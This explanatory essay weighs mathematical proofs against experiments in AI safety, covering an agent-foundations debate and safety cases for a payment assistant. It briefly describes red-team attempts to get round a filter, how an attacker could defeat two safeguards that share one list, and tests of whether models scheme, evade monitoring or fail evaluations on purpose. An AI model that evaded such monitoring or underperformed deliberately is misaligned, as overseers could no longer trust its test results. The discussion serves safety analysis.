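But a guarantee about behaviour that nobody has yet observed has no such record to support it. By Friedman's standard, Bentley's assumption about overflow was an excellent theory for years. Anyone who checked whether the assumption was realistic could have refuted it on the first day by having the machine add two large numbers, without needing a large array. An engineer can often test an axiom directly, long before she could observe the failure it would cause if it were false.

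Friedman meant his test to cover only predictions about the things a theory is for, so we can't use it to judge a theory's predictions about a kind of behaviour we haven't observed. Success with one kind of behaviour doesn't reliably carry over to another, either. For example, Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities predicted what language models would choose but not how well they would write.

The effect of a slightly false assumption also depends on the subject. Barwise notes that nearly true axioms lead to nearly true conclusions, provided the world is "continuous enough". If an engineer gets the weight of a lorry slightly wrong, her figure for the load on a bridge will be only slightly wrong. De Millo and colleagues point out that programs lack this continuity, because changing a single bit can ruin one. A small error in an axiom about software can therefore be as bad as a large one.

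### Theorems about agents that nobody has built

The same disagreement exists in agent foundations, a field that tries to work out mathematically what agents are and how they behave, whatever they are made of. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) says he plans no experiments because powerful agents don't exist yet, he expects them to be deadly by default, and present AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He thinks people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and of learning algorithms, but don't understand what follows from them.

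Altair's main analogy is the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what machines can and can't compute, and Altair doubts that experiments resolved any of the difficulties Turing met. People also designed the first general-purpose programming languages before any computer could run them, and developed much of the theory of quantum computing before quantum computers existed.

A long comment under the post attacks nearly every step of this. The critic makes four main objections:

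- People remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did, so the famous successes are a biased sample.
- Researchers can already study people, who are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and they can cheaply run experiments on current AI models. If a theory applies to neither, there is little reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AI systems.
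- Altair does lack some information, namely how far the systems that he cares about behave like agents at all.
- Computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition. Many other ideas have resisted one.

Another commenter answered that Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines all began with thinking, and that most experiments come to nothing too. The critic replied that such ideas lasted because scientists later tested them against observations and discarded the ones that failed.

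Altair said the critic had read him too broadly. By "experiments" he meant things like training a neural network, not every kind of contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he intends to look for ways to apply it. After more than three years he has no such theory to check, and he would not be surprised if developing one took a few more.

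That answer removes much of the disagreement. Proving that a theorem follows from its axioms doesn't require an experiment, and Turing didn't use one. Whether the axioms are true of a particular system is a separate question, and checking them is more useful than worrying about them. In the dispute about expected utility, for example, it took an experiment to show that some of the apparent evidence came from forcing language models to choose.

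As Altair also mentions, nuclear physicists got their first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. But they had first measured how uranium absorbs and releases neutrons and built many piles too small to sustain a reaction, so they could test their premises safely before relying on the conclusion. AI agents have become considerably more capable since Altair wrote, which gives his field more to test its premises on.

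A more radical objection is that people should iterate instead of proving things. On this view, a proof prepared in advance always misses something, because unexpected things happen. People who believe they have only one chance to get powerful AI right should put their effort into creating more chances, by developing it in small steps and learning from each failure.

Supporters of theorems reply that they would also work iteratively, using test results to refine their assumptions. They also want assurances that hold when a system becomes more capable, meets unfamiliar conditions or faces an adversary, and past trials are a poor guide to these cases. The critic of one-shot proofs accepted that data should improve theories rather than replace them, and objected mainly to working on theory alone.

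Which approach deserves more effort depends on whether people can see a failure and survive it. An unapproved payment costs a company some money and appears on its statement, so the company can learn by trial and error. Trial and error won't work for a system that behaves well only in tests, or for one whose first visible failure is a catastrophe. In those cases people can still test and revise the axioms, for example by repeatedly trying to get round a filter while the assistant behind it is too weak to do much harm.

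### Safety cases

In practice, engineers combine proofs with observations. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with each claim tied to its evidence and assumptions. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them. For the payment assistant, the main claim might be that there is less than a 1% chance this year of an incident that costs the company more than £5,000 in forbidden payments.

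| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Every request goes through the filter | An inspection of the network, and two weeks of attempts to get round the filter | The testers were as resourceful as a real attacker |
| The filter forwards only listed accounts | A machine-checked proof | The program that runs is the one in the proof |
| The list contains only approved accounts | Two employees sign off every change | The same fraud doesn't deceive both of them |
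| A failure would stay small | The bank pays at most £5,000 a day, and somebody compares its statement with the approvals every morning | The morning check doesn't depend on the filter's records |

Only one row contains a proof, but the fitted failure rate is also useful for estimating how soon a gap in the filter would be noticed. At 100 forbidden requests a month, the assistant makes about three a day, so a gap would probably show up on the statement within a day or two.

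Writing the argument out also shows where safeguards depend on each other. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the filter fails this year, and a 5% chance that the morning check then misses the failure. If the two are independent, the chance of a larger loss is 4% × 5% = 0.2%, below the 1% in the main claim. But if the check uses the same list as the filter, an attacker who adds an account to that list defeats both. The chance of a larger loss could then be as high as 4%, and the safety case fails even though the proof about the filter is still valid.

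AI developers have begun to use safety cases. In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced in its Frontier Safety Framework that it would review safety cases before releasing models that had reached certain dangerous levels of capability, and it extended the practice to some large-scale internal uses. Earlier that year, its researchers proposed a safety case whose central claim is that a model is unable to do serious harm by scheming, or secretly working against the people who oversee it. They tested whether models could get round monitoring and how well the models understood their own situation, and found no worrying levels of either ability in the leading models of the time.

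A case of that kind depends mostly on observations, but it also needs the premises that a model which fails the tests would also fail in real use, and that it did not fail them on purpose. The case no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, whereas the proof about the filter still holds.
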